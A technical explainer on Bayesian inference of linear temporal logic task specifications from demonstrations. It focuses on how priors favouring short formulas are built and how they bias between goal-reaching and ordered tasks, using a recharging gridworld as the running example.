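# Inferring temporal-logic task specifications from demonstrations with a prior for short formulas

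## The inference problem: from observed behaviour to a temporal formula

Specification inference from demonstrations is the problem of watching an agent act and inferring a formula that describes the task it is trying to perform. The formula is usually written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for reasoning about programs. LTL adds operators over time to propositional logic, so a formula can express "eventually reach the charger" or "never touch lava". An engineer can check new runs against such a formula, compute a controller that satisfies it, or use it as a reward signal in reinforcement learning. Writing the formula by hand is slow and error-prone, but showing a robot the task is often easy.

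Any finite set of demonstrations fits many formulas. A robot that walks to a charger may have the task "reach the charger", "reach the charger without touching lava", or "go through the doorway and then reach the charger". Most methods prefer short formulas, either through a prior probability that falls with length or through a search that stops at the shortest formula that fits. This preference can favour tasks that depend only on the states the agent reaches over tasks that depend on the order of events, or the other way round, sometimes regardless of the data.

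### The recharging gridworld

*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a small example. A robot moves north, south, east or west on a grid where some tiles are coloured. Yellow tiles recharge the robot, red tiles are lava, blue tiles are water and brown tiles dry it off. The robot must reach a yellow tile without touching a red one. If it steps on a blue tile, it must step on a brown one before reaching a yellow one.

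Each colour gives a proposition, a yes-or-no fact about the current state, such as "the robot is on a yellow tile". A labelling function, which most methods take as known, maps each state to the propositions true in it. One run of the robot produces a trace, the sequence of states or of the propositions true in them. If "white" means a tile where none of the four propositions is true, a run might produce the trace white, blue, brown, yellow. In the 2017 paper, a trace also records the action at each step, and all traces have the same length.

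A specification is a rule that accepts some traces and rejects the rest. The robot's task accepts white, blue, brown, yellow and rejects white, blue, yellow, in which the robot recharges while wet. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues define a specification as a set of traces. A formula describes such a set, and many formulas, some much longer than others, describe the same set. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the set from the formula because a preference for short descriptions applies to formulas.

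### Temporal operators on finite traces

Runs of a robot end, so the relevant version of the logic is LTLf, which is LTL on finite traces. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, give the standard definition. A formula is either a proposition or a combination of smaller formulas by ¬ (not), ∧ (and), X (next) or U (until). Number the positions of a trace from 0 to *last*. Then, at position i:

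- a proposition is true if it holds in the state at i, and ¬ and ∧ have their usual meaning;
- X φ is true if i < *last* and φ is true at i + 1;
- φ U ψ is true if ψ is true at some position j, with i ≤ j ≤ *last*, and φ is true at every position k with i ≤ k < j.

The other two operators are abbreviations. F φ ("eventually") stands for *true* U φ, and G φ ("always") stands for ¬F¬φ. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0.

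| Formula | Condition on the trace | Satisfies it | Does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| F yellow | some tile is yellow | white, blue, yellow | white, blue, brown |
| G ¬red | no tile is red | white, blue, yellow | white, red, yellow |
| X blue | the second tile is blue | white, blue, white | blue, white, white |
| ¬yellow U brown | some tile is brown, and no yellow comes before it | white, brown, yellow | white, yellow, brown |

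Temporal operators need care at the end of a finite trace. On a trace with a single tile, X blue and X ¬blue are both false because there is no next position. "Until" requires its right-hand side to come true, so the trace white, white, white fails ¬yellow U brown. The formula (¬yellow U brown) ∨ G ¬yellow also accepts traces that reach neither colour. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that GF φ and FG φ, which differ on infinite traces, both mean on finite traces that φ holds at the last position.

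English phrases such as "brown before yellow" are ambiguous. The formula F(brown ∧ F yellow) requires a visit to brown and a later visit to yellow, but it also allows visits to yellow before brown. The formula ¬yellow U brown forbids yellow before the first brown but doesn't require the robot to reach yellow at all. The trace yellow, brown, yellow therefore satisfies the first formula but not the second.

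Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues write their rules with operators that look backwards. H φ ("historically") is true if φ has held at every position so far, and P φ ("once") if φ has held at some position so far. φ S ψ ("since") is true if ψ held at some position so far and φ has held at every position after it. De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues (2020), in *Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, evaluate such formulas at the last position of the trace. The rule about water then reads:

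H((yellow ∧ P blue) → (¬blue S brown))

Whenever the robot is on yellow and has ever been on blue, it must have stood on brown and kept off blue since. The trace brown, blue, yellow breaks the rule, because there the robot dried off before it got wet. With future operators the same rule is G(blue → ((¬yellow U brown) ∨ G ¬yellow)). De Giacomo and colleagues show that past and future operators have the same expressive power on finite traces, but in the worst case their translation from past to future makes a formula triple-exponentially larger. A task can therefore be short in one notation and long in the other. (Letters vary too: Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, a survey, use P for "previously", the backward counterpart of X.)

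A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) is another way to write a specification. It reads the trace one step at a time, moves among finitely many memory states, and accepts or rejects the trace at the end. Every LTLf formula has an equivalent DFA, which may be doubly exponential in the size of the formula. Some DFAs have no equivalent LTLf formula, such as a DFA that accepts exactly the traces of even length.

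### Likelihood times prior

The observer knows the environment, M: its states, its starting state, the available actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. This is a Markov decision process without its reward. The observer also has a class Φ of candidate specifications and a collection X of demonstrations, which are traces that an agent produced while trying to perform the unknown task. The agent's policy is unknown, and so is its rate of success. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues state the goal as finding the φ in Φ with the highest probability given M and X. By Bayes' rule that probability is

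P(φ | X, M) = P(X | φ, M) · P(φ | M) / Σ P(X | ψ, M) · P(ψ | M),

where the sum runs over all ψ in Φ. The factor P(X | φ, M) is the likelihood, the probability of the demonstrations if φ were the agent's task, and P(φ | M) is the prior. The denominator is the same for every candidate, so the specification with the highest posterior probability, the MAP specification, is the one that maximises likelihood times prior. For a comparison of two candidates the denominator cancels:

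posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a prior makes a short formula eight times as probable as a long one, and each independent demonstration is twice as probable under the long one. After one demonstration, the short formula is still four times as probable. After three, the two are equally probable, and after four, the long formula is twice as probable. If each demonstration is equally probable under both formulas, the odds stay at eight to one regardless of the number of demonstrations. This happens, for instance, when the two formulas agree on every trace that can occur in the environment and the likelihood depends only on which of those traces a formula accepts.

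The set of candidate formulas Φ, the likelihood and the prior must each be chosen. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) restricts Φ to conjunctions of three kinds of clause: conditions that must always hold, subtasks that the agent must eventually complete, and orderings between subtasks. The likelihood requires a model of how an agent with a given task behaves. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2021) note that the maximisation is ill-posed without one. Formula length usually enters through the prior.

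### Demonstrations and labelled examples

Much of the work on learning temporal formulas uses labelled traces instead of demonstrations. In the standard setting that Neider and Roy describe, the learner receives traces already sorted into positive and negative examples and looks for the smallest formula that every positive trace satisfies and every negative trace violates. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026), the learner picks the traces itself and asks a teacher to label them. In both settings, a label indicates only whether the target formula accepts the trace. The learner doesn't have to explain why an agent would have produced the trace, which need not come from an agent at all.

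Demonstrations come without negative examples. If they are treated only as positive examples, the problem is degenerate, because the smallest formula that fits any set of positive examples is *true*, which accepts everything. The observer can compensate for the missing negatives because the agent was trying to do something and could have acted otherwise. The 2021 paper by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues illustrates this on an eight-by-eight version of the gridworld, where wind pushes the robot down with probability 1/32 regardless of its action. The robot tries to move left, slips into the water, detours to a drying tile, and heads downward. The recording stops before it has recharged. A more direct route to a yellow tile was open, so the detour is surprising if the task is only to recharge and avoid lava, and much less surprising if the robot must dry off first. The observer needs to know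 which routes were available to draw that conclusion, so the formal problem includes the dynamics. The wind also means that a demonstration can fail to complete the intended task.

The word "demonstration" does not always mark this difference. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, use it for traces labelled positive or negative, and the survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) groups both kinds of data as examples of good and possibly bad behaviour. Shah and colleagues take an intermediate approach, using labelled demonstrations but weighing formulas by Bayes' rule, with a likelihood that does not use the environment's dynamics.

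The problem grew out of inverse reinforcement learning and specification mining. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell formalised in 2000, the observer looks for the reward function that best explains an agent's behaviour. Later researchers recast this as Bayesian inference and used the principle of maximum entropy to allow for imperfect demonstrators. Specification mining belongs to formal verification, where engineers often need specifications that nobody has written down. Tools such as Texada take a formula template and find every instance of it that a set of software logs satisfies. In 2017 and 2018 Kasenberg and Scheutz, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, and Shah and colleagues still assumed an agent with a purpose, as in inverse reinforcement learning, but inferred a logical formula instead of a numerical reward. They did so partly because a learned reward is hard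 to read as a task and can produce the wrong behaviour when the environment changes slightly. Work on inferring rewards has since moved towards rewards that depend on past events. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) uses an agent's optimal policy to recover an automaton that assigns rewards, without observing the rewards themselves, but cannot distinguish between automata that lead to the same behaviour in the given environment. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) also removes the need to observe propositions.

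### When a task needs memory

A reward in reinforcement learning normally depends on the current state or transition, and the agent maximises the sum of rewards over time. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that for some pairs of environment and task, no such reward can express the task. They say a reward expresses a task in a given environment when the values it induces meet the task's constraints, for example by ranking trajectories as the task does.

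A specification ranks traces only as accepted or rejected. So a task is state-based (or Markovian) in a given environment if some reward on current states adds up to the same total for every accepted trace that can occur there, and to a single lower total for every rejected one. Otherwise the task is history-dependent (or non-Markovian), and telling success from failure requires memory of earlier events.

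Even a goal as simple as F yellow can be state-based or not, depending on when the episode ends. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for each step on a yellow tile. If the episode ends when the robot reaches yellow, every successful trace earns 1 and every other trace earns 0, so the task is state-based. If the episode continues, a trace with three steps on yellow earns 3, and an agent that maximises reward will linger there. Giving the reward only once requires one bit of memory to record whether the robot has already reached yellow. *J-P: MDP. FP. PP.* (2024), a technical report on expected rewards, uses the same device in general form. It redirects every transition out of a target state to a new sink state, which turns the probability of reaching a target into an expected total reward. G ¬red likewise needs one bit to record whether the robot has touched lava, unless touching lava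 ends the episode.

Whether a task requires memory depends as much on how the states are described as on when the episode ends. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) describes a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if somebody asked for it earlier and is still waiting. That reward is non-Markovian if the state records only current requests and deliveries, but adding a variable for an outstanding order makes it Markovian. For the rule about water, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues count two bits of history, whether the robot is wet and whether it has recharged while wet. If the episode ends at the first yellow tile, the robot doesn't need to remember whether it recharged while wet. If the state description also includes wetness, the robot needs no further memory.

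Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) state the general version in *Reward Machines*. A reward machine is a finite automaton that outputs rewards as it reads a trace. One memory state is enough for any Markovian reward. With more memory states, the rewards can be non-Markovian over the environment's states but are still Markovian over pairs of environment state and memory state. Any task that needs only finite memory therefore becomes state-based once the right memory is added to the state. An observer still inferring the task does not know what memory to add, and recording the entire history instead makes the number of states grow exponentially.

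A task can depend on history even when the order of events doesn't matter. For example, F yellow ∧ F brown accepts the two visits in either order, but halfway through a run, the current tile alone doesn't determine which visit is still to come.

The formula alone also doesn't determine whether a reward on current states can express the task. On a grid with no blue tiles, the rule about water excludes no possible trace, so the full recharging task and the plain task "reach yellow, avoid red" accept the same possible traces. If the episode ends at yellow or red, a reward on current states can express both, even though the formula for the full task still contains a clause about the order of blue, brown and yellow.

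## How formula length is turned into a prior probability

A prior for short formulas needs a measure of length and a rule that turns lengths into probabilities. Researchers differ on both, and their choices can change which task is most probable.

### Four measures of size

The most common measure is the number of nodes in a formula's syntax tree, which has one node for every occurrence of an operator or a proposition. The rule about water from the recharging gridworld,

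G(blue → ((¬yellow U brown) ∨ G ¬yellow)),

has seven operators and four propositions, so its size is 11.

In *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, Neider and Gavran (2018) count distinct subformulas instead. They merge identical branches of the tree, so ¬yellow and the yellow inside it each occur twice but count once, and the size falls to 9. Roy and Huang keep the tree but treat a negated proposition as a single leaf. Each ¬yellow then takes one node instead of two, and the size is again 9.

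Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues write the task as a DFA and count the bits needed to encode it. A DFA for the rule about water has three memory states: dry, wet and failed. A blue tile leads from dry to wet, a brown tile from wet back to dry, and a yellow tile from wet to failed. The encoding omits all other transitions because they leave the state unchanged. With n states and m remaining transitions, the length is of order m log n. A simple code could use 2 bits for a transition's start state, 2 bits for its end state, and 3 bits for which of the five kinds of tile triggers it. The three transitions then take 21 bits, and the number of states and the set of accepting states take another 5.

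| Measure | What adds to the size | Rule about water |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax-tree nodes | every occurrence of an operator or proposition | 11 |
| Distinct subformulas | every different subformula, once | 9 |
| Tree with negated propositions as leaves | as for tree nodes, but ¬yellow is one node | 9 |
| Automaton encoding | bits that describe states and transitions | 26 bits |

The two 9s are a coincidence. In an example from Neider and Gavran, (p U Gq) ∨ FGq, the tree has 8 nodes whichever way negation is counted, but the formula has only 6 distinct subformulas because Gq occurs twice. This formula is also much longer than it needs to be. Any trace that satisfies p U Gq also satisfies FGq, so the whole formula is equivalent to FGq, which has 3 nodes. Both formulas have the same smallest DFA, because it depends only on which traces the task accepts.

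A formula's length depends as much on which operators are available as on the counting rule. Some authors add "weak until", written W, which works like U except that the right-hand side need not come true. The rule about water then becomes G(blue → (¬yellow W brown)), with 7 nodes instead of 11. The rule has 10 nodes when written with the original paper's backward-looking operators.

The reasons given for these measures differ. Neider and Gavran want small formulas because people find them easier to read, and because a formula of unlimited size can just list the differences between the positive and negative examples. Neither reason implies that agents usually have tasks with short formulas. Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, also limit how deeply temporal operators may nest. They point out that formulas nested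 more than three deep are hard to interpret and are uncommon among widely used specification patterns. A prior needs evidence about frequency, and the second point provides some, but about the formulas engineers write rather than the tasks agents pursue. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues appeal to Occam's razor.

### The exponential prior

The standard way to turn size into probability is

P(φ) ∝ exp(−λ · size(φ)),

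where λ is a positive number that the designer chooses. Each additional unit of size divides the probability by e^λ. At λ = ln 2, or about 0.69, every extra node halves it, and a formula with three nodes fewer than its rival starts with odds of eight to one. At λ = 3, every extra node divides the probability by 20.

λ sets how much evidence a longer formula needs to overcome its lower prior probability. If each demonstration is twice as probable under the longer of two formulas, that formula needs λ / ln 2 demonstrations to make up for each extra node, which is one demonstration at λ = ln 2 and more than four at λ = 3. As λ goes to infinity, no finite amount of evidence can make up for an extra node, and the MAP specification becomes the shortest formula with nonzero likelihood. Searching for the shortest formula that fits is therefore the limiting case of the length prior. Neider and Gavran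 state no preference among formulas that tie for shortest.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use a posterior proportional to exp(−(size + θ · surprise)), where surprise is the negative natural logarithm of the likelihood and θ is a weight. This ranks candidates in the same order as a length prior with λ = 1/θ. They set θ to 1 in their experiments, so a candidate whose automaton is one bit larger ranks higher only if it makes the demonstrations more than e times as probable. The meaning of λ depends on how size is measured, so λ = 1 applied to syntax-tree nodes would be a different prior.

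### Why λ cannot be too small

The probabilities of all formulas must add up to 1, so the weights exp(−λ · size) must have a finite sum. The number of formulas grows exponentially with size, so the sum is finite only if λ is large enough for the weights to shrink faster than the number of formulas grows.

The threshold follows from the way formulas are built. Let Z be the sum of the weights. Every formula is a proposition, a one-place operator such as F applied to a formula, or a two-place operator such as U that joins two formulas. In each case the top node contributes a factor of e^(−λ). With *a* propositions, *u* one-place operators and *b* two-place operators, Z therefore satisfies

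Z = e^(−λ) · (a + u·Z + b·Z²).

This quadratic equation has a real solution only if

e^λ ≥ u + 2√(ab).

The sum is infinite for any smaller λ. The right-hand side of the inequality is also the factor by which the number of long formulas grows with each extra node. *The Complexity of Learning Linear Temporal Formulas from Examples* (2021) gives the number of LTL formulas of size k as a constant times 7^k / k^1.5, so the threshold is λ = ln 7, or about 1.95. The inequality gives the same factor of 7 for a language with two propositions, the operators X, F and G, and the connectives ∧ and ∨.

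*Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* (2023) gives a cruder count for the same five operators. There are at most 4^k tree shapes up to size k and at most (|Σ| + 5)^k ways to label each one, where |Σ| is the number of letters that can stand at the leaves, so there are at most (4|Σ| + 20)^k formulas. For two letters this bound is 28^k, so any λ above ln 28, about 3.33, is certainly large enough, though much larger than necessary.

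Each extra one-place operator adds 1 to the growth factor, which depends on the numbers of propositions and two-place operators through a square root. Roy and Huang's language has three one-place operators (X, F and G) and four two-place ones (U, ∧, ∨ and →), and each proposition gives two possible leaves, itself and its negation. With three propositions, the growth factor is 3 + 2√24, about 12.8, so λ must be at least 2.55. With twelve, the factor is 22.6 and λ must be at least 3.12. Setting λ = 3 therefore gives a valid prior for three propositions but not for twelve.

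A λ above the threshold gives a prior that strongly favors short formulas. Sampling from it is equivalent to building a formula from the top down with a probabilistic grammar that either stops at a leaf or applies an operator at each node. For Roy and Huang's language with three propositions and λ = 3, the grammar stops at a leaf with probability 0.77, applies a one-place operator with probability 0.15, and applies a two-place operator with probability 0.08. Formulas with no operators except negation, such as "yellow", therefore have 77% of the prior probability, although they constrain only the first state of the trace. Even at the smallest λ that works, they have 38%.

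A designer can also choose the grammar's probabilities directly, so that each operator lowers a formula's prior by its own factor. If U is half as probable as F at each node, each U lowers the prior by an additional factor of two relative to F. The generation process is certain to finish only if a node has, on average, at most one subformula directly below it.

Capping the size of formulas makes the sum finite for any λ, but if λ is small, most of the prior can fall on long formulas. Roy and Huang's language with three propositions has 16 million formulas of size 8 and 1.7 million smaller ones. At λ = ln 2 and a cap of 8, each formula of size 8 is less probable than any shorter formula, but together the formulas of size 8 hold 81% of the prior. The prior therefore favors short formulas when an observer looks for the single most probable one, but an observer who averages predictions over all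 formulas starts out almost certain that the task formula is long.

The designer can avoid this by assigning a probability to each size and dividing it equally among the formulas of that size. In this language, that division alone makes a formula with one more node about 12.8 times less probable, because more formulas share the probability assigned to its size.

The sum Z, like the denominator in Bayes' rule, doesn't affect which specification is the MAP estimate. It does matter for statements such as "this task has a probability of 90%" and for methods that sample from the posterior.

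### One behaviour, many spellings

The exponential prior assigns probabilities to formulas, but an observer usually wants the probability of a behaviour, meaning the set of traces that a task accepts. A behaviour's prior probability is the sum of the prior probabilities of all the formulas that describe it. Every behaviour has infinitely many such formulas. For example, F yellow, FF yellow and F yellow ∨ F yellow all describe the same behaviour, as does F yellow ∨ (F yellow ∧ χ) for any formula χ.

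Longer spellings add little weight to a behaviour if λ is above the threshold. At λ = 3, FF yellow adds 5% to the weight of F yellow. Spellings of equal size add more. A conjunction of three different clauses has six orders and two ways to place the brackets, so it has at least twelve spellings of the same size, and its behaviour has at least twelve times the weight of any one of them. At the threshold of 2.55, a formula that is one node shorter is 12.8 times as probable as any one of these spellings. If that formula has a single shortest spelling, the two behaviours are almost equally probable once the twelve spellings are added up.

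Search programs remove duplicates to save time, but doing so also changes the prior. Roy and Huang discard formulas such as FFφ, GGφ and Gφ ∧ Gψ, which have shorter equivalents, and any formula in which a two-place operator has identical sides. Together with a limit on nesting depth, this reduces the 17.7 million formulas of size 8 or less to an average of 3.9 million. If a program kept only one formula for each behaviour, the shortest, that behaviour's weight would be exp(−λ · size), and the conjunction of three clauses would lose its factor of twelve. Two programs with the same λ can therefore rank two behaviours differently because one removes more duplicates.

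Simple rewriting rules don't catch every duplicate. When Roy and Huang compared their learner's hypothesis with all remaining candidates, they still found an average of 12 to 20 equivalent formulas per run. In specific environments, where formulas count as equivalent if they agree on every trace that can occur, they found about 300.

Without a length penalty, equivalent formulas can dominate the prior. *On the Uniform Distribution of Regular Expressions* (2021) describes this problem for regular expressions, another notation for sets of strings. If one side of a union matches every string, the other side has no effect, however long it is. Koechlin and colleagues had shown that, after simplifications of this kind, a random expression has a constant expected size regardless of its original length. Choosing uniformly among long expressions therefore repeatedly yields the same few languages.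 Temporal formulas have the same problem, since φ ∨ *true* is equivalent to *true* for every φ.

### A prior over clauses

Most of these difficulties shrink if the prior covers only formulas of a fixed shape. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, write every candidate as a conjunction of three groups of clauses:

- **Global clauses** have the form G τ, where τ is a condition such as staying clear of a threat.
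- **Eventual clauses** have the form π → F ω, where ω means that a subtask is complete. They apply only if the condition π holds at the start.
- **Ordering clauses** have the form π₁ → (¬ω₂ U ω₁). They forbid the agent to complete subtask 2 before subtask 1, if the condition for subtask 1 holds at the start.

The conditions let one formula cover several situations. In an example from the 2023 journal version by Shah and colleagues, a dessert spoon must be on the table only if the menu includes dessert. The designer supplies the candidate conditions, subtasks and propositions, so the observer only has to infer which clauses belong to the task.

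The prior treats the three groups as independent. For global and eventual clauses, the sampling program includes each candidate with a fixed probability, which Shah and colleagues set to 0.8 in all their experiments. Adding one such clause to a formula therefore makes it four times as probable (0.8/0.2). In one of their test scenarios, an agent moves among five threats and four points of interest, which gives nine candidate clauses. The formula with all nine is 4⁹, or about 260,000, times as probable as the formula with none.

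This prior favours formulas with more clauses. Written as an exponential prior over the number of clauses, it has λ = −ln 4, or about −1.39. A clause G τ adds three nodes to the formula tree, counting the ∧ that joins it to the rest, so an exponential prior over nodes with λ = 3 would set odds of about 8,100 to one against it. To penalise extra clauses, the inclusion probability would have to be below one half.

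Shah and colleagues explain that their likelihood lets a restrictive formula with a low prior probability overtake a simpler formula with a higher one. But with their setting of 0.8, the more restrictive formula already has the higher prior probability if the difference lies in global or eventual clauses. The setting makes sense if the designer lists only conditions that probably matter, such as threats that an aircraft would normally avoid. It makes less sense for a long list of everything that could conceivably matter, because it implies that, on average, four-fifths of the list is part of the task.

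### Three priors for the order of subtasks

The ordering clauses come from a directed graph whose nodes are the subtasks. Each subtask must precede all of its descendants in the graph, and every such pair yields one clause. Shah and colleagues give three programs for sampling the graph.

The *single chain* program draws a random permutation of all the subtasks and requires the agent to follow it. With n subtasks, each permutation has probability 1/n!. Tasks in which some subtasks can come in any order have a prior probability of zero, so no number of demonstrations can make them probable.

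The *sets of chains* program also starts with a random permutation, then cuts it into chains. After each subtask, it starts a new chain with probability 0.3 and otherwise continues the current one. The agent must follow the order within each chain, but the chains don't constrain one another.

The *forest* program builds a set of trees, so one subtask can precede several others that have no order among themselves. It inserts the subtasks one at a time in random order. A new subtask joins an existing tree with probability proportional to the tree's size, or starts a new tree with probability proportional to a constant, which Shah and colleagues set to 5. If the subtask joins a tree, the program repeats the same choice among the branches below the root.

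For two subtasks, visiting brown and visiting yellow, the programs give these prior probabilities:

| Program | No required order | Brown first | Yellow first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single chain | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sets of chains | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Forest | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

With sets of chains, each of the two possible orders is more probable than no required order, even though requiring an order adds a clause. With the forest program, no required order is ten times as probable as either order.

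The gap widens with more subtasks. For four subtasks, the sets-of-chains program draws no ordering with probability 0.027 and any particular complete order with probability 0.014. A complete order takes six clauses, which add 42 nodes to the formula, yet the prior odds against it are less than two to one. Under the forest program, those odds are 63,000 to one. Shah and colleagues describe the forest prior as favouring longer chains, but the printed program, with the constant at 5, does the opposite. The longer chains in their results must therefore have another source, such as the branching graphs that only the forest program can draw or a difference between the printed program and the code.

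The template removes most, but not all, cases where different formulas mean the same thing. An ordering clause π₁ → (¬ω₂ U ω₁) already requires the agent to complete subtask 1 whenever π₁ holds, because "until" requires its right-hand side to come true. This makes the eventual clause for subtask 1 redundant. In a complete order of four subtasks, the eventual clauses for the first three are all redundant. Each can be included or omitted, so eight different formulas describe the same behaviour.

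### A penalty on conjuncts

Kim, Muise and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications for Contrastive Explanations*, also use templates, but they penalise additional clauses. Their system, BayesLTL, searches for a formula that is true of one set of plans and false of another, so its traces are labelled. Every candidate is a conjunction of copies of a single template, each filled in with different propositions. The seven templates include G p, F p, p U q and "whenever p occurs, q follows later".

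The prior is the product of three factors:

P(φ) = P(template) · P(number of conjuncts) · P(propositions).

The designer can set the probability of each template, for example to favour G over U, but in the experiments all seven are equally probable. The number of conjuncts follows a geometric distribution, so each additional conjunct multiplies the prior probability by 0.7, a mild penalty equivalent to λ = 0.36 per conjunct. Kim and colleagues introduce this penalty to keep explanations concise and prevent overfitting. For example, adding the irrelevant clause F(earth_is_round) to an explanation that already works gives a formula with a lower posterior probability.

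The length of a conjunct does not affect the prior. G p has two nodes, while the template for "p eventually becomes true and stays true", FGp ∧ G(p → (p W G¬p)), has twelve. Both count as one conjunct, so they have the same prior probability at equal template weights. The prior likewise penalizes a clause about order, such as p U q, no more than a clause about reaching a goal.

The factor for the propositions, P(propositions), is the mean weight over all the places where a proposition occurs. A proposition's weight can reflect how informative it is to the reader of the explanation. Suppose a, b and c have weights 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the conjuncts use the pairs (a, b), (a, c) and (b, c). The mean is one third. A grammar that chose each proposition independently would instead multiply the six weights, giving 0.0004. With an average, a formula can mention more propositions without losing probability,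 as long as they are equally informative.

The factor of 0.7 per conjunct is therefore the only penalty on length, and it is too weak to offset the growing number of formulas. The smallest block-stacking problem on which Kim and colleagues tested BayesLTL has 16 propositions, so a template with one proposition gives 16 formulas with one conjunct and 11,440 with seven. If all propositions have equal weight, the seven-conjunct formulas have 84 times as much total weight as the one-conjunct formulas. As with the capped exponential prior, most of the prior probability lies on long formulas, even though the single most probable formula is as short as possible.

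Restricting each formula to one template excludes some tasks entirely. Kim and colleagues applied BayesLTL to simulated air-combat exercises that an expert had sorted into successes and failures. The formula that would have perfectly separated the two sets combined clauses from different templates, so its prior probability was zero.

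## Whether short formulas favour reaching goals or following an order

A length prior can favour reaching goals, following an order, or neither, depending on how the designer measures length. The table below gives the number of nodes in each task's formula and the number of states in the smallest DFA that accepts the same traces. The state counts include a "failed" state where the task has one.

| Task | Formula | Nodes | DFA states |
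|---|---|---|---|
| Reach g | F g | 2 | 2 |
| Visit a and b in any order | F a ∧ F b | 5 | 4 |
| Visit a, then b | F(a ∧ F b) | 5 | 3 |
| Visit a, then b, with no earlier visit to b | (¬b U a) ∧ F b | 7 | 4 |
| Dry off between water and charger | G(blue → ((¬yellow U brown) ∨ G ¬yellow)) | 11 | 3 |

The formulas for "visit both" and "visit a, then b" use the same five symbols in a different arrangement, but their automata differ in size. If the order is free, the DFA needs four states: no visits yet, only a, only b, and both. If b must follow a, it needs only three: waiting for a, waiting for b, and finished, because a visit to b before a has no effect.

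The formulas for visiting n goals in any order and in a fixed order both have 3n − 1 nodes: n propositions, n copies of F, and n − 1 copies of ∧. The DFA for any order needs 2ⁿ states, one for every set of goals the agent may have visited so far, while the DFA for a fixed order needs n + 1. For five goals, each formula has 14 nodes, but the automata have 32 and 6 states.

A prior that measures length in nodes therefore gives the two formulas equal probability, so the choice between them depends on the demonstrations. A prior on the number of automaton states favours the ordered task. If each extra state halves the prior probability, the prior odds in favour of the ordered task are two to one for two goals and 67 million to one for five.

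This neutrality holds between single formulas, but not when an observer adds up all the formulas that describe the same behaviour. Rearranging the conjunctions gives 12 ways to write "visit all three goals" and 4 ways to write each particular order, so a task that allows any order is three times as probable as one that requires a particular order. But three goals have six possible orders, with 24 formulas in total, so the prior odds are two to one that some complete order is required.

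Roy and Huang also limit temporal depth, the largest number of temporal operators on any path from the top of the syntax tree to a leaf. F a ∧ F b has depth 1, and F(a ∧ F b) has depth 2. For n goals, the depth is 1 if the order is free and n in the nested formula for a fixed order. Most of Roy and Huang's searches allow a depth of 2, which excludes the nested formula for three goals in order. A depth limit therefore favours free order, whereas a prior on automaton states favours a fixed order.

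### The price of a strict order

The formula F(a ∧ F b) allows visits to b before a. Forbidding them requires (¬b U a) ∧ F b, which has two more nodes than "visit both" but the same number of DFA states. A prior on node count therefore favours "visit both" over this stricter formula, by four to one at λ = ln 2 and about 400 to one at λ = 3, while a prior on state count favours neither.

The penalty grows faster in the template of Shah and colleagues, where a chain of n subtasks needs one ordering clause for each pair of subtasks. That is n(n − 1)/2 clauses, or 45 for ten subtasks. If each clause halved the prior probability, 45 clauses would reduce it by a factor of about 35 trillion.

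Many of these clauses can be redundant. If a must precede b, and b must precede c, a must precede c. For four subtasks without conditions, clauses for neighbouring pairs give a 17-node formula, and clauses for all pairs give a 32-node formula that accepts the same traces. The extra pairs matter when the clauses have conditions, as they do in Shah and colleagues' template. If the condition for b is false, the clause that puts b before c has no effect, and only the clause for a and c keeps those two in order.

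### One automaton or several

The automaton for visiting goals in any order is large because a single machine has to track which goals have been visited. Lauffer, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations*, instead use several small DFAs, which together accept a trace only if each one does. "Visit all n goals" then needs n two-state DFAs.

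They measure the size of a DFA with m states, f accepting states, an alphabet of k letters, and z transitions that change the state as

3 + 2 ln m + 2 ln k + (f + 1) ln m + z(ln k + 2 ln m).

For several DFAs, they add the sizes and subtract the parts that the descriptions share. With an alphabet of five kinds of tile, their formula gives these sizes:

| Goals | Any order, one DFA | Any order, one DFA per goal | Fixed order, one DFA |
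|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29.3 | 18.4 | 18.2 |
| 3 | 83.8 | 24.8 | 24.9 |
| 4 | 246.3 | 31.1 | 32.0 |

If the prior falls by a factor of e for each unit of size, encoding the task as a single DFA favours visiting two goals in a fixed order over visiting them in any order by about 64,000 to one. Allowing several DFAs cuts this ratio to 1.15 to one, and for three or four goals the preference switches to visiting them in any order.

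Lauffer and colleagues tested the new code on the recharging gridworld. They reran the 2021 search procedure of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues on the same two demonstrations, but allowed it to use several small DFAs. The result matched the true task exactly, whereas the single DFA from the original experiment accepted some tile sequences that violate the task. The search is random and this is only one task, so the comparison doesn't show how often the code matters, but it fits Lauffer and colleagues' explanation that the code steers the search towards tasks that are simple to write in it.

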